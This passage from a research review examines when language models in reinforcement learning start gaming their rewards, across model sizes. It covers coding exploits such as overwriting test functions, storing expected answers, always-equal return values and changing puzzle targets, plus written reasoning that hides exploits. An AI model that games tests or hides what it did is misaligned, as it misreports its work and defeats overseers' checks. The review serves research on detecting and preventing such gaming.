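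The gap also worked for choosing a checkpoint at the larger sizes. At 7B and 14B it peaked at the same checkpoint as the true reward, so choosing by the gap would have lost no true reward. At 32B the gap peaked at step 325 and the true reward at step 400, and choosing by the gap would have lost 0.13% of the true reward. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest proxy reward would have lost between 0.45% and 1.81%. All these losses are small because the true reward was fairly flat near its peak. A developer can recognise a peak only after passing it, so the gap is better suited to choosing among saved checkpoints than to deciding when to stop a run.

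Its main limitation is that it depends on the rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap narrowed until the end while the true reward rose, so both measures were reasons to continue training. With the rubric, the same three panel models preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of questions, but without it they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78%. On a seven-point scale, training had raised completeness by about 1 point but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.9.

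About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including particular content, and little penalised errors or padding. Answers nearly tripled in length. The policy was exploiting the rubric itself, and neither a better judge applying the same rubric nor the self-internalisation gap can detect this. This also limits the comparison of sizes, because the higher true reward of the 14B and 32B policies was measured with these rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues report no rubric-free ratings for those two models, so their answers may have improved less than the true reward suggests.

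## Coding with weak tests: a size threshold between 1.5B and 7B

People are less likely to disagree about what counts as gaming when tests grade a program than when a language model grades an answer too generously. A program that passes nearly all of a weak set of tests but fails nearly all of the complete set has almost certainly exploited the weak one. Beigi and colleagues tracked their 14B coding model's scores on both sets, then repeated the training at other model sizes. A program could exploit the weak tests in three ways: by stopping the test run before any check failed, returning a value that counts as equal to every expected answer, or changing how the testing tool reports failures.

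### The 14B run, step by step

Besides the pass rates, the researchers measured what the model could work out about its tests. At each checkpoint, they showed it the same problems with finished programs and asked whether each program solved the problem, whether it would pass a limited set of tests, and whether there was a specific way it could pass while being wrong. Two other language models graded the answers. In the table, each ability starts at the step where its score crossed 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

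| Step | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 | The model could assess whether a program solves the problem |
| 47 | It could predict what the weak tests accept |
| about 100 | The true pass rate peaked at 0.49 |
| 103 | The model could explain how a wrong program might pass |
| 164 | The exploit rate reached 25% and stayed above it at the next evaluation |
| End of training | The true pass rate was 0.12 and the exploit rate about 0.65 |

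The model learned the intended skill before the exploit. Its true pass rate reached its maximum by about step 100, roughly 60 steps before exploit onset, so the order is the same for any skill-onset threshold the model reached.

The exploit then replaced the skill, and the true pass rate fell by three quarters. Exploits probably received more reward on average than genuine attempts to solve the problem, because even at its best the model failed the complete tests on about half of its programs.

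The model's explanations changed too. The researchers gave it a fixed set of wrong programs that pass the weak tests and classified its reasoning about them. At step 40, the reasoning described 82% of these programs as correct solutions and 11% as wrong. By step 200, it described 14% as correct and 74% as wrong.

### A warning 40 steps ahead

Beigi and colleagues combine the three questions into one probe score. It is the share of a fixed set of exploit programs for which the model's answers to all three questions earn at least 4 points out of 5. The higher the score, the sooner sustained exploitation followed:

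| Probe score | Time until exploit onset |
|---|---|
| about 0.15 | more than 60 steps |
| about 0.35 | about 40 steps |
| about 0.55 | about 20 steps |

Averaged over runs, the probe score passed 0.35 near step 124, which was 40 steps before exploit onset. The score also adds information beyond the current exploit rate. Among 200 checkpoints from before onset, those with an exploit rate below 5% but a high probe score had an average exploit rate of 37% twenty steps later. Those that already exploited the tests in 15% to 30% of rollouts but had a low score reached only 25%.

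This warning gives early notice of the exploit, but it comes after the true pass rate peaked near step 100. A developer who stopped training at step 124 would have to go back to an earlier checkpoint to get the best model. The ability to assess correctness appeared long before the peak, but honest programming also requires it, so it is not a sign of gaming by itself.

The score has other weaknesses. Beigi and colleagues call the 0.35 threshold descriptive, although nearby values gave the same order of events. The graders see no test results and reward clear, specific answers, so an answer that is confidently wrong about whether a program is correct can also earn points. The probe requires known exploit programs, which a developer facing an unforeseen loophole would not have.

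Even so, nearly a third of the exploit knowledge that direct questions revealed was absent from the reasoning the model wrote while solving problems. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found a wider gap in some models trained with the same kinds of loophole. The written reasoning hid or disguised about 30% of exploits in two Qwen coding models, and nearly all in Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 3 12B.

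Beigi and colleagues could also detect the three abilities in the 14B model's internal activations a few steps before they showed in its answers. Removing the matching activation patterns lowered the exploit rate by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on ordinary coding fell only from 0.61 to 0.59. This suggests that the abilities help produce the exploits. But removing the patterns also made ordinary failures more common, so the researchers do not present it as a clean remedy.

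EleutherAI tried a different warning method, which estimates the probability of exploits while they are still rare. It gave GPT-OSS 20B the opening words of reasoning that leads to an exploit and recorded how often an exploit followed. It then weighted each exploit by how likely GPT-OSS 20B was to write those opening words itself, relative to how likely the model that supplied them was to write them. At the first checkpoint, the estimate was about 100,000 times too low.

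This is probably because early exploits did not start from a plan to cheat. At checkpoint 15, the reasoning for 62.5% of successful exploits contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass", compared with 16.7% at checkpoint 44. EleutherAI describes the early exploits as apparently accidental and the later ones as deliberate, which resembles the shift in the 14B model's explanations.

The trend in EleutherAI's estimates correctly predicted whether each type of exploit would become common in all 16 cases. But the test was easy, because eight of the ten negative cases came from models that had not trained on exploits. The 20B model also learned from worked examples rather than by reinforcement learning, so its exploits may have developed in a different order.

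### Correct rewards suppress the exploit without erasing it

Beigi and colleagues copied the 14B model at about step 180, when its exploit rate was 40%, and continued training the copies with different rewards. Under the true reward, the exploit rate fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, while honest solutions recovered towards 49%, about the level of their earlier peak. The probe score barely changed, from 0.74 to 0.71. Under random rewards, it fell back towards 0.15, which the researchers give as the level for honest training.

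After 80 steps of correct rewards, Beigi and colleagues brought back the weak tests. The exploit rate reached 25% again in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time. They conclude that the correct reward had stopped the model from using the exploit but had not removed its ability to use it.

But the two figures have very different starting points, because the first run began with a model that had not yet learned the exploit and the second with one that still used it in 3% of rollouts. In the first run, checkpoints with an exploit rate below 5% and a high probe score passed 25% within about 20 steps. The exploit therefore returned in the second run about as fast as it had spread in the first once the model knew it. Learning the exploit was the slow part, and training with the correct reward had not undone that learning.

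When the researchers closed two of the three loopholes, the model shifted to the remaining one. Exploits of that loophole rose to between 49% and 61% of rollouts within 60 steps, depending on which one was left open. The model became better at explaining the loophole 12 to 17 steps before it began to exploit it more often.

### Final exploit rates at three sizes

Beigi and colleagues repeated the training with Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, using the same tests and training budget. At 7B to 8B, they also compared three model families, using a base model (trained only to predict text) and an instruction-tuned model (trained further to follow requests) from each.

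| Model | Final probe score | Final exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.74 | above 0.48 |
| OLMo, base | 0.60 | 0.45 to 0.50 |
| OLMo, instruction-tuned | 0.68 | above 0.48 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 0.65 | 0.45 to 0.50 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.82 | 0.48 |

All of these values come from the end of training. Beigi and colleagues do not report when each model size began exploiting the tests, so the comparison can't show whether the 14B model started gaming before the 7B one, or whether the 7B model learned to program before it learned to exploit the tests. They also list a 32B model in their set-up but give no figures for it in the size comparison.

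The researchers call the pattern threshold-like because visible gaming appears only in models that also have a substantial probe score. The exploit rates alone fit a gradual rise just as well. The rate increases by about 0.18 for each doubling of size from 1.5B to 7B, and by 0.17 from 7B to 14B. Extended to smaller models, a straight line through these points would reach zero at just over 1B, so the trend must bend somewhere, but the three values give no evidence of a jump between 1.5B and 7B.

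An abrupt shift like the one in simulated traffic could still occur between 1.5B and 7B. Testing a 3B model would help locate it, and the *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024) lists one in the same series. The report also shows that coding performance rises with size, so the larger models in the comparison were probably better at honest programming as well as at exploiting the tests. This makes it harder to tell which difference mattered.

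The 1.5B model might also have needed more training before its exploit rate rose. The 14B model's exploit rate rose from 25% to 40% in about 16 steps, or roughly 0.04 in log-odds per step. At that pace, a model at 8% would reach 25% in only about 30 more steps. However, Beigi and colleagues describe the 1.5B run as having converged, and its probe score was still below the level reached more than 60 steps before onset in the main experiment. A longer run would show whether the exploit rate would have risen.

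Model family made little difference among the base models. Instruction tuning raised the probe score in all three families. The instruction-tuned Llama had the highest score of all the models compared, but it exploited the tests less than the other two instruction-tuned models and the 14B Qwen model did. The researchers suggest that safety training partly kept the model from using exploits it could explain. A developer would therefore need to recalibrate the probe for each model before relying on it to forecast when gaming will start.

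### Smaller models that exploit and larger ones that do not

Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only coding with program tests and a controlled set of known loopholes, and that their probes don't prove that the three abilities are the only route to gaming. Other coding experiments confirm that the size at which gaming appears depends heavily on the set-up.

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) observed near-total exploitation in models well below 7B. They trained models on programming problems and allowed them to overwrite the function that runs the tests, without suggesting it. A program earned 0.5 points if it compiled and 3 more if it passed every test.

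| Model | Final exploit rate | Problems solved after this training | Problems solved after training without access to the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.9% | 1.9% | 6.8% |
| Phi-4-mini, 4B | 99.9% | 1.2% | 15.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 79.0% | 11.5% | not reported |
| Qwen3 8B | 75.2% | 14.0% | not reported |

The most direct size comparison here is between the two Qwen3 models. The larger one, twice the size of the other, had a slightly lower final exploit rate. Wu and Tang also warn that Qwen3 models had already undergone reinforcement learning before release, which could affect how they respond to more of it.

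The researchers recorded all of training for the Llama and Phi models. From the first step, a large share of rollouts tried to rewrite the tests, but most failed because the new tests contained checks that the model's own program could not pass. Between about steps 10 and 25, both models went back to honest attempts, with little success. They then returned to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with statements that always succeed, and exploits soon dominated. The pattern held in five repeated runs of each model.

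So the model tried to exploit the tests before it showed the skill, and an exploit that worked took over before the skill had developed far. The order was the opposite in the 14B run. Step counts are not comparable across projects. For example, Wu and Tang used a learning rate 70 times that of Hu and colleagues, which could make everything happen in fewer steps.

Wu and Tang also tested whether honest success delays the exploit. They limited the number of correct rollouts that could influence each update to between 50 and 10, out of 256 per step. In both models, the exploit took over sooner when the limit was lower. Given easier problems, Phi kept solving them honestly and never went back to rewriting the tests. Llama solved fewer of the easier problems and still ended up exploiting. These results fit Prime Intellect's finding that an exploit spreads faster when the model can't improve at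 the task.

Experiments by Hu and colleagues hint at how model size affects when exploitation begins. They trained four models for 500 steps on hard competition problems, with the same three kinds of loophole that Beigi and colleagues used. Before reinforcement learning, they gave each model synthetic documents about the testing environment. All four learned to exploit the tests, but Qwen2.5-Coder-7B did so later and less often than the others. Its 14B counterpart favoured a different loophole, so the difference between them may come from the loophole rather than size. Llama 3.1 8B is barely larger than the 7B Qwen model and favoured the same loophole, but it started using it sooner.

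These runs don't easily show when the intended skill appears. Hu and colleagues checked each program with a stricter evaluator that blocks the three loopholes but uses the same test cases. The Qwen models passed it mainly by writing the expected answers directly into their programs, which is another exploit. In a second set of runs, a system message described the loopholes, and the pass rate on the weak tests rose while the strict pass rate stayed near zero in all four models, so on problems this hard, models can learn to game the tests without learning the intended skill.

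Models above 7B can also fail to learn an exploit. EleutherAI could not produce high exploit rates in a set of runs that mostly used Qwen3 models with 8B and 14B parameters. The group varied the mixture of exploits and the training settings, and in some runs let the models try again after feedback, but the models learned faster only when the prompt explicitly asked them to look for exploits. Some exploit types were difficult, and each problem allowed only one type.

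Much of the disagreement about size may come from differences in how readily models attempt the exploit at the start of training. Wu and Tang's 3B and 4B models tried to rewrite the tests from the first step, while EleutherAI's larger models looked for exploits only when prompted to. Earlier fine-tuning can also change this readiness in models of the same size. In *Countdown-Code*, it led several models to learn an exploit that they did not learn through reinforcement learning alone.

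## What a model learned before reinforcement learning: the Countdown-Code experiments

Before reinforcement learning starts, a language model has been trained on large amounts of text and usually on worked examples, either of which can contain exploits. Khalifa and colleagues built Countdown-Code to measure how much this earlier exposure matters. They trained eight models, four small and four larger, against the same flawed check, with and without earlier examples of how to cheat it.

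### Solving the puzzle or changing the check

In the Countdown puzzle, a player combines given numbers using arithmetic, with each number used once, to reach a target. Given 6, 83, 96 and 10 and the target 57, one solution is 83 − 96/6 − 10. In the coding version, the model receives two files. One lists the numbers and the target and has a blank for the expression, and the other contains the function that checks it. The prompt tells the model to edit the solution so that the test passes, but the model must return both files, so it can also change the test.

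The proxy reward comes from running the model's returned test on its returned solution. The true reward requires an expression that reaches the original target using the original numbers. An answer that earns the proxy reward but not the true reward is an exploit, so identifying exploits doesn't require judging the model's intentions.

Two trained models failed to solve the puzzle above and cheated in different ways. A Qwen2.5 model with 7B parameters rewrote the check so that it accepted anything, and left the expression empty. The 3B version tried three sums, changed the target from 57 to 175 and submitted 96 + 83 + 6 − 10, which equals 175. Nearly all of the 7B model's exploits disabled the check, while all of the 3B model's exploits changed the target. Only the 7B model had been trained on examples of cheating before reinforcement learning, which probably explains the difference.

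### Reinforcement learning without examples of cheating

Khalifa and colleagues first trained the eight off-the-shelf models with GRPO, using eight rollouts per puzzle. Only Qwen2.5 3B and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B learned to exploit the check.

The models form four pairs, each with a smaller and a larger model from roughly the same family, and size did not predict which models learned the exploit. Only the smaller model learned it in the general Qwen2.5 pair, only the larger one did in the Qwen2.5-Coder pair, and neither did in the Qwen3 and Llama pairs.

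In the training curves of both models that cheated, the exploit took hold at about the time the true reward levelled off, so their progress on the puzzles came before the cheating. This resembles Prime Intellect's finding that a hidden word spread faster when the model could no longer improve at its visible task.

### About 190 examples of cheating

Developers often fine-tune a model on a stronger model's solutions before reinforcement learning, and some of those solutions may contain cheating that nobody noticed. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned the eight models on about 15,600 worked examples, about 190 of which (1.2%) showed the exploit, and then repeated the reinforcement learning.

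| Model | Exploit rate, reinforcement learning only | Exploit rate, fine-tuning first | True reward as the exploit set in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | not learned | under 20% | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | not learned | near zero | – |
| Qwen2.5 3B | about 60% | under 20% | levelled off |
| Qwen2.5 7B | not learned | 85% to 96% | fell |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | not learned | under 20% | – |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | learned | learned within 100 steps | levelled off |
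| Qwen3 4B | not learned | under 20% | – |
| Qwen3 8B | not learned | learned within 100 steps | fell |

Qwen2.5 7B cheated on 96% of puzzles when it always chose the most probable next token and on 85% when it sampled with ordinary randomness.

After fine-tuning, the larger model cheated more in three of the four pairs. Without fine-tuning, the same models showed no such pattern on the same puzzles, which weakens what would otherwise be decent evidence for a size threshold somewhere between 4B and 7B. Qwen2.5 7B didn't learn the exploit without fine-tuning but used it on most puzzles afterward, with no change in size. Llama 3.1 8B barely used it in either condition.

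Unlike the other models, Qwen2.5 3B cheated less after seeing examples of cheating. Nearly 99% of the examples were honest solutions, which may have given it a better way to earn reward than changing the target.

Khalifa and colleagues also trained the two size groups differently. They updated all the weights of the 3B and 4B models, but for the 7B and 8B models they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which saves memory by freezing the original weights and training a small set of added ones. Every comparison between a small and a large model in the table is therefore also a comparison between two training methods. They used the same learning rates for both methods, but a rate that suits one may not suit the other. It isn't clear which group this would have helped.

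The results also provide little information about onset. The larger models adopted the exploit within 100 steps, but that is only an upper limit on when they did so, and the figure of under 20% for the smaller models measures how far they got. By the low threshold that Lyu and colleagues use, a rise of 5 percentage points, some of the smaller models might have started gaming the reward, possibly as early as the larger ones.

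The true reward for Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B fell as they learned the exploit. These models could solve some of the puzzles, but they switched to a trick that worked every time. The cheating also transferred to ordinary programming problems from the website LeetCode. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, 14% of those from Qwen2.5 7B and 10% of those from Qwen3 8B and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B were cheats. A model could therefore learn an exploit on one task and use it on a quite different one.

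### A larger dose in a small model

The 3B model was large enough to reach a much higher exploit rate than it showed after fine-tuning. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained the same Qwen2.5 3B model on Countdown-Code, but 10% of their worked examples showed the exploit. The model rarely cheated after fine-tuning alone, but its exploit rate was above 96% after reinforcement learning, even in two variants that penalised it for moving away from its starting point. One pass through their 15,000 puzzles took only about 117 steps.

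With a dose roughly eight times larger, a 3B model reached the level that the 7B model had reached with the smaller dose. Damani and colleagues also used a lower learning rate and several times as many rollouts per step, so the dose may not explain the whole change. Either way, the threshold moves so much with the training recipe that it is weak evidence about the effect of parameter count.

With enough examples of cheating, the 3B model also learned the exploit before the intended skill. Reinforcement learning on the proxy reward made it abandon the arithmetic almost immediately. Adding a reward for resembling the worked examples raised its true accuracy from about 20% to 60%, close to the result of training on the true reward, so the model was capable of learning the task.

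Lyu and colleagues kept model size fixed and deliberately varied the dose. Before any fine-tuning, their 1.5B policy almost never produced the empty answers that fool a judge. Only 19 of 174,760 sampled responses fell into one of the 14 types they tracked. At that rate, a 256-rollout training step would contain about 0.03 of them, and it would take more than 8,000 steps to collect the 234 rewarded samples that preceded the fastest takeover. Consistent with this estimate, three 300-step control runs against the most easily fooled judge showed no exploitation.

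Lyu and colleagues then replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples with 14 types of exploit. Each type made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and they rotated the shares so that every type received each dose once. On hard problems, an exploit took hold in 12 of 21 runs. A developer would probably notice that much contamination, but when they planted only two types, at 3% to 3.8% of the examples in total, an exploit took hold in all six runs. The effect of dose in the main experiment narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056), so the evidence for a difference between some exposure and none is stronger than the evidence for exactly how gaming varies with dose.

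Earlier training can affect how often a model games its rewards even if it includes no examples of gaming. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, preliminary work by Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, trained models on documents that discussed whether Claude tends to game its rewards but never demonstrated it. Depending on the documents, the models gamed their rewards more or less often afterwards. Removing every worked exploit from the training data would therefore not guarantee that two models start out equally inclined to cheat.

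### Able to exploit but not inclined to

EleutherAI tried to produce high exploit rates by reinforcement learning in Qwen3 models with 8B and 14B parameters and failed, which looks puzzling beside these results. Both models are larger than the 3B model that learned to cheat at Countdown without any examples. EleutherAI's problem descriptions even contained hints, disguised as specifications, logs or error messages, from which a model could in principle work out the exploit.

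EleutherAI then turned to fine-tuning, which let it separate the ability to find exploits from the inclination to use them. It trained four models for ten passes over 371 examples covering 13 types of exploit, and tested them on 13 other types. Qwen3 4B was too weak to study further, because it failed to find many of the exploits and made mistakes even when it tried to solve the problems honestly. The middle two models give the clearest comparison:

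| Model after fine-tuning | New exploits found when asked to look | Exploits used when not asked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | about 35% | about 25% |
| Qwen3 32B | about 35% | under 5% |

The two models were about equally able to find new exploits, but GPT-OSS, the smaller model, used them unasked at least five times as often. The results for Qwen3 4B suggest that size affects ability, at least up to a point. Above that point, something in how the two companies trained their models apparently mattered more than size.

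EleutherAI suspects that the same reluctance explains why Qwen3 learned slowly under reinforcement learning. This remains untested because the group used fine-tuning again when it moved on to GPT-OSS 20B, partly due to software problems with reinforcement learning.

A general tendency of Qwen3 models to avoid exploits can't be the whole explanation either. In *Steering RL Training* (2025), Wong, Engels and Nanda used reinforcement learning to get Qwen3 4B to exploit programming problems, and Wu and Tang did the same with Qwen3 4B and 8B. In both projects, the model could overwrite its own tests.

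### Exploits that work everywhere

Overwriting the tests works on any problem. In EleutherAI's environment, by contrast, each problem accepts only one of 26 types of exploit, so an exploit that earns reward on one problem usually fails on the next.

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, show why this could decide whether reinforcement learning amplifies an exploit that a model already produces. A model uses the same parameters for every prompt. When it produces an exploit on a prompt that accepts it, the update makes that exploit more likely everywhere. When it produces the exploit on a prompt that rejects it, the score is below average and the update makes it less likely everywhere. In their simplest approximation, the exploit gains on the correct answer when

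u > V,

where u is the share of prompts that accept the exploit and V is the share of the model's answers that currently pass. If EleutherAI's 26 types were equally common, u would be about 0.04, and any model that passed more than 4% of the time would tend to unlearn each of them. For a trick that disables the tests on every problem, u is 1 and the condition holds until the model passes every time.

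Li and colleagues tested this on a tiny network of about 100,000 parameters that multiplies single digits. They first trained it from scratch on data in which 3% of the answers were planted errors, and the verifier accepted one wrong answer per prompt. Before reinforcement learning, wrong answers made up about 13% of the answers the verifier accepted. Reinforcement learning cut that share to 2.5% when each wrong answer worked on only one of the 64 prompts. When the same wrong answer worked on all of them, the share ended at 16% on average across ten runs, which ranged from 2% to 56%. At three times the learning rate, the share rose by 60 percentage points for the wrong answer that worked on every prompt and still fell for those that worked on only one. At even higher rates, the share rose for those as well, so the condition is only a rough guide.

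If the condition holds for language models, an exploit has to work on more prompts before training favours it in a larger model, because a larger model usually passes more often from the start and so has a higher V. Scale would then protect against narrow exploits but do little against universal ones.

Zhang (2026) found in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* that reinforcement learning did not amplify naturally occurring flaws in test suites, which tend to be narrow. Zhang trained three coding or general models of 1B to 1.5B parameters for 400 steps on short Python problems with about three tests each. Some wrong programs passed the tests, but after the first few steps their share of the rewarded programs stayed flat in two models and declined in the third. The models had already written the same wrong programs before this training.

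For one of the three models, an audit of all 2,821 programs that earned reward but failed a much larger set of tests confirmed that 48% were wrong. The rest failed because of faults in the larger test set or could not be confirmed as wrong. An exploit rate like this has no onset during reinforcement learning, because the model already had it at the start. Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer runs.

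### What a clean comparison by size would hold fixed

Most comparisons of model size use models released by companies, which rarely publish their training data. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Echo Chamber* by training models of 150M and 1B parameters from scratch on the same public data. The data included mathematics solutions in several recognisable formats, some as short programs and some in ordinary language. During reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems, each model dropped all but one format. The 150M models usually settled on a simple kind of program, and the 1B models on ordinary language, even though it was their least common format at the start.

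So model size affected which behaviour became dominant even when the data was held fixed. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model was better at answering correctly in ordinary language. These behaviours were all honest ways to solve a problem, but the same design would work for exploits. Researchers could include a known number of cheating examples in the training data of models of several sizes, then record the exploit rate throughout reinforcement learning.

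Their results also show that such an experiment would be sensitive to the data. Doubling the amount of one dataset reversed which format a 150M model settled on, even though the mix of formats before reinforcement learning had hardly changed. Two models that cheat equally often at the start may therefore still not be comparable.

Later stages of training need the same care. Wu and Tang chose Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2 3B for their main experiments because neither had gone through recent forms of reinforcement learning, which could have taught exploits or concealed them. A size comparison would also need the same fine-tuning method for every model and a learning rate tuned separately for each size. Countdown-Code mixed full training and LoRA. Repeated runs are also essential, as *Steering RL Training* stresses for comparisons between remedies.

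Starting frequencies are harder to handle, because scale may affect exploit onset by changing them. Suppose that after identical fine-tuning a 3B model cheats in 0.5% of its attempts and a 7B model in 2%, perhaps because the larger one learns more from each example. If the 7B model then reaches exploit onset first, that result is enough for a developer who only wants to know what will happen with a larger model. Testing whether larger models amplify exploits faster requires adjusting the doses until both models cheat equally often before reinforcement learning. The same choice arises with difficulty, since a fixed set of puzzles is easier for the larger model.

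Either version requires measuring how often each model produces the exploit and the genuine solution before reinforcement learning. Without that measurement, a difference between a small and a large model could come from their training data alone. Çağatan and Zhao scored all four of their models on the gridworlds before training, but average scores don't show how often each model took the exploit. Lyu and colleagues measured the frequencies directly by sampling 4,000 responses per fine-tuned model and problem set. This takes little compute, since 4,000 responses is about 5% of the rollouts in one of their training runs.

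## Forecasting onset: 325 coding runs at 0.6B and 4B

Deng and colleagues came closest to such a comparison. They trained Qwen3 0.6B and Qwen3 4B with the same fine-tuning method and default learning rate, and repeated each set-up about ten times. Before training, they sampled up to 1,024 responses per problem to measure how often each model produced the exploit and how often it produced a genuine solution. Their 325 runs, with every rollout labelled, are the largest known record of exploit onset at two model sizes. However, their aim was to forecast when gaming would take over in a planned run, not to isolate the effect of size.

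### Two loopholes and three labels

The models wrote programs for medium and hard LeetCode problems, most of which come with dozens of tests. A program earned 0.5 points if it compiled and 3 more if it passed either the full tests or a weaker check that a loophole exposed.

Most of the runs used Wu and Tang's loophole, in which the model can overwrite the function that runs the tests. The prompt named this function but didn't show it or mention that the model could replace it. In a smaller set of runs, the weaker check ran only the example tests printed in the problem statement, so a program could pass by storing the expected answers. The prompt for these runs asked for the most minimalist code that passes the examples, which comes close to inviting the exploit.

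Each rollout received one of three labels: correct, exploit or other. For the printed examples, a program counts as an exploit only if it passes every example and fails every other test, so a partly working program is labelled "other".

The definition for overwritten tests is much broader. It covers both failed attempts and programs that solve the problem but also include a harmful test function. Deng and colleagues call a test function harmful if it accepts a placeholder program that always returns 0, rejects a known correct solution, or checks strictly less than the full tests do.

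The broad exploit label affects any comparison between the exploit and the skill, because the share of programs labeled correct can fall while the model still solves as many problems as before. In *Steering RL Training*, which used the same loophole, the trained 4B model exploited the tests 79% of the time on new problems. In another 14% of cases, it solved the problem but still defined its own test function. Deng and colleagues would probably label most of these solutions as exploits.

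| Loophole | Model | Set-ups | Runs | Average length of a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriting the tests | 0.6B | 20 | 195 | 239 steps |
| Overwriting the tests | 4B | 11 | 110 | 193 steps |
| Storing the example answers | 0.6B | 1 | 10 | 360 steps |
| Storing the example answers | 4B | 1 | 10 | 400 steps |

Exploit onset is the first step at which half of all rollouts are exploits.

### Onset at the two sizes

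*SimHack* shows the onset steps for both models only in plots, and its results tables list how far each forecast missed the real onset. Its discussion of what speeds up gaming covers the order of the problems and the number of rollouts but not model size. The runs could show whether the 4B model starts gaming before the 0.6B one. Because Deng and colleagues also recorded correct programs at every step, the runs could also show whether each model learned the task before it started gaming. The researchers plan to release the data, which would let others make both comparisons.

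*Steering RL Training* gives an approximate onset time for the 4B model. With nearly identical settings, Qwen3 4B exploited the tests, or tried to, in 0.09% of rollouts at the start, and gaming took over within about 80 to 100 steps. But the threshold for takeover was looser, because exploits only had to outnumber correct programs in a single step. On hard problems, that can happen long before exploits reach half of all rollouts. The project did not train a 0.6B model.

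The spread between repeated runs is easier to estimate. For each of eight 4B set-ups, Deng and colleagues repeatedly split ten runs at random into two groups of five and compared the groups' median onsets. In the seven set-ups where gaming typically took over before the end, the two medians differed by 27% on average, ranging from 9% to 45% depending on the set-up.

If onsets are roughly normally distributed, a typical difference of 27% between two medians of five corresponds to a standard deviation of about 45% of the average onset, or about 40 steps for a model that typically starts gaming at step 90. Even with ten runs per size, the median onsets of a small and a large model would have to differ by around 45% to stand out clearly from chance. Many comparisons have only one run per size, and in those a gap of ten or twenty steps is very weak evidence that model size affects onset.

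### What changed the onset

In the hidden-word experiments, words that the model already used more often took over sooner. Deng and colleagues found that this doesn't always hold for coding exploits. The clearest evidence comes from runs that differed only in the order of the problems. The exploits' overall starting frequency was identical in these runs, but gaming took over at very different times.

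One reason is that a count of exploits before training can include both behaviours that later spread and behaviours that don't. When the check used only the printed examples, most programs that passed just those examples were wrong implementations. Programs that stored the answers were much rarer, but they eventually dominated training. Storing the example answers works on almost any problem with printed examples, whereas a wrong implementation is a mistake about one problem.

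Sampling more rollouts per problem made onset earlier, probably because each step is then more likely to contain a rare exploit. With 16 problems per step, going from 16 to 64 rollouts per problem raises the number of samples per step from 256 to 1,024. At a starting exploit frequency of 0.09%, this raises the chance that a step contains at least one exploit from 21% to 60%.

This effect is on the number of steps. The expected number of exploits per thousand rollouts doesn't change, so gaming starts after fewer total rollouts only if onset falls to less than a quarter of the original step count. More rollouts also speed up ordinary learning. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* varied the number of rollouts per problem between 4 and 32 for 7B models learning mathematics, and the models with more rollouts made fewer errors after training on the same number of problems.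 More rollouts could therefore make both the exploit and the skill appear earlier without changing their order.

One of the eight 4B set-ups used a learning rate of 0.00003 instead of the default 0.00007. Its forecasting errors are exactly zero, both for the simulator and for the comparison between groups of five runs. Runs that never reach onset count as reaching it at their last step, so the zeros almost certainly mean that gaming hardly ever took over in this set-up.

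The lower learning rate probably only delayed the exploit. If the speed of learning is proportional to the rate, the 80 to 100 steps in *Steering RL Training* would become roughly 190 to 230, which is about where the 4B runs ended. The rate also shrank during each run, which would slow a late exploit further. The lower rate would presumably slow learning of the intended skill as well.

The shared default rate of 0.00007 may suit one model better than the other, which also complicates the comparison by size, as it did for the story-writing policies.

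Developers often order training problems from easy to hard because this can help a model learn. In these runs, this order led to earlier onset than many of the alternatives. Deng and colleagues suggest that it puts most of the hard problems late in training, when the model has already discovered the exploit and few correct programs compete with it.

Wu and Tang found that exploits take over sooner when honest success is scarce, which supports this explanation. Their easier problems also kept one model honest, so easy problems don't seem to encourage gaming by themselves. The risk of gaming in an easy-first order probably comes from the long run of hard problems at the end.

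### How the simulator works

Deng and colleagues wanted to predict onset without an expensive training run. Their simulator, which contains no language model, stores the probabilities that the policy will produce a correct program, an exploit or some other failure on each problem, and estimates how training changes them.

The simulation starts from the frequencies measured before training. At each step, it takes the next problems in the planned order and samples their outcomes from the current probabilities. It then assigns rewards and calculates each rollout's advantage as GRPO does. These advantages change the probabilities for all problems, including those not in the step.

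The simulator works with log-odds relative to failure, ln(p/p_other), where p is the probability of an exploit or a correct program and p_other is the probability of failure. For each behaviour on each problem, it keeps an offset, which is the amount by which training has raised or lowered the log-odds since the start. In simplified form, the update is

new offset = (1 + A) × old offset + b.

The additive part, b, pushes a behaviour up or down regardless of how much training has already changed it. The multiplicative part, A, strengthens or weakens the change that training has already made. Both depend on the outcomes the simulator has just drawn and the problems it drew them for.

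As an invented example, suppose a step contains four rollouts on problem 1. One exploits the tests and earns 3.5 points, while the other three compile but fail and earn 0.5 each. The average is 1.25 and the standard deviation is 1.30, so the exploit's normalised advantage is (3.5 − 1.25)/1.30 = 1.73. Averaged over the four rollouts, the exploit contributes a signal of 1.73/4 = 0.43.

Now consider problem 2, which was not in this step. Before training, the model solved it 4% of the time, exploited it 1% of the time and failed 95% of the time. Earlier training has given the exploit an offset of 1, so its current probability is 2.7%. Let the influence of exploits on problem 1 over exploits on problem 2 be 0.3 for the multiplicative part and 1 for the additive part. Then

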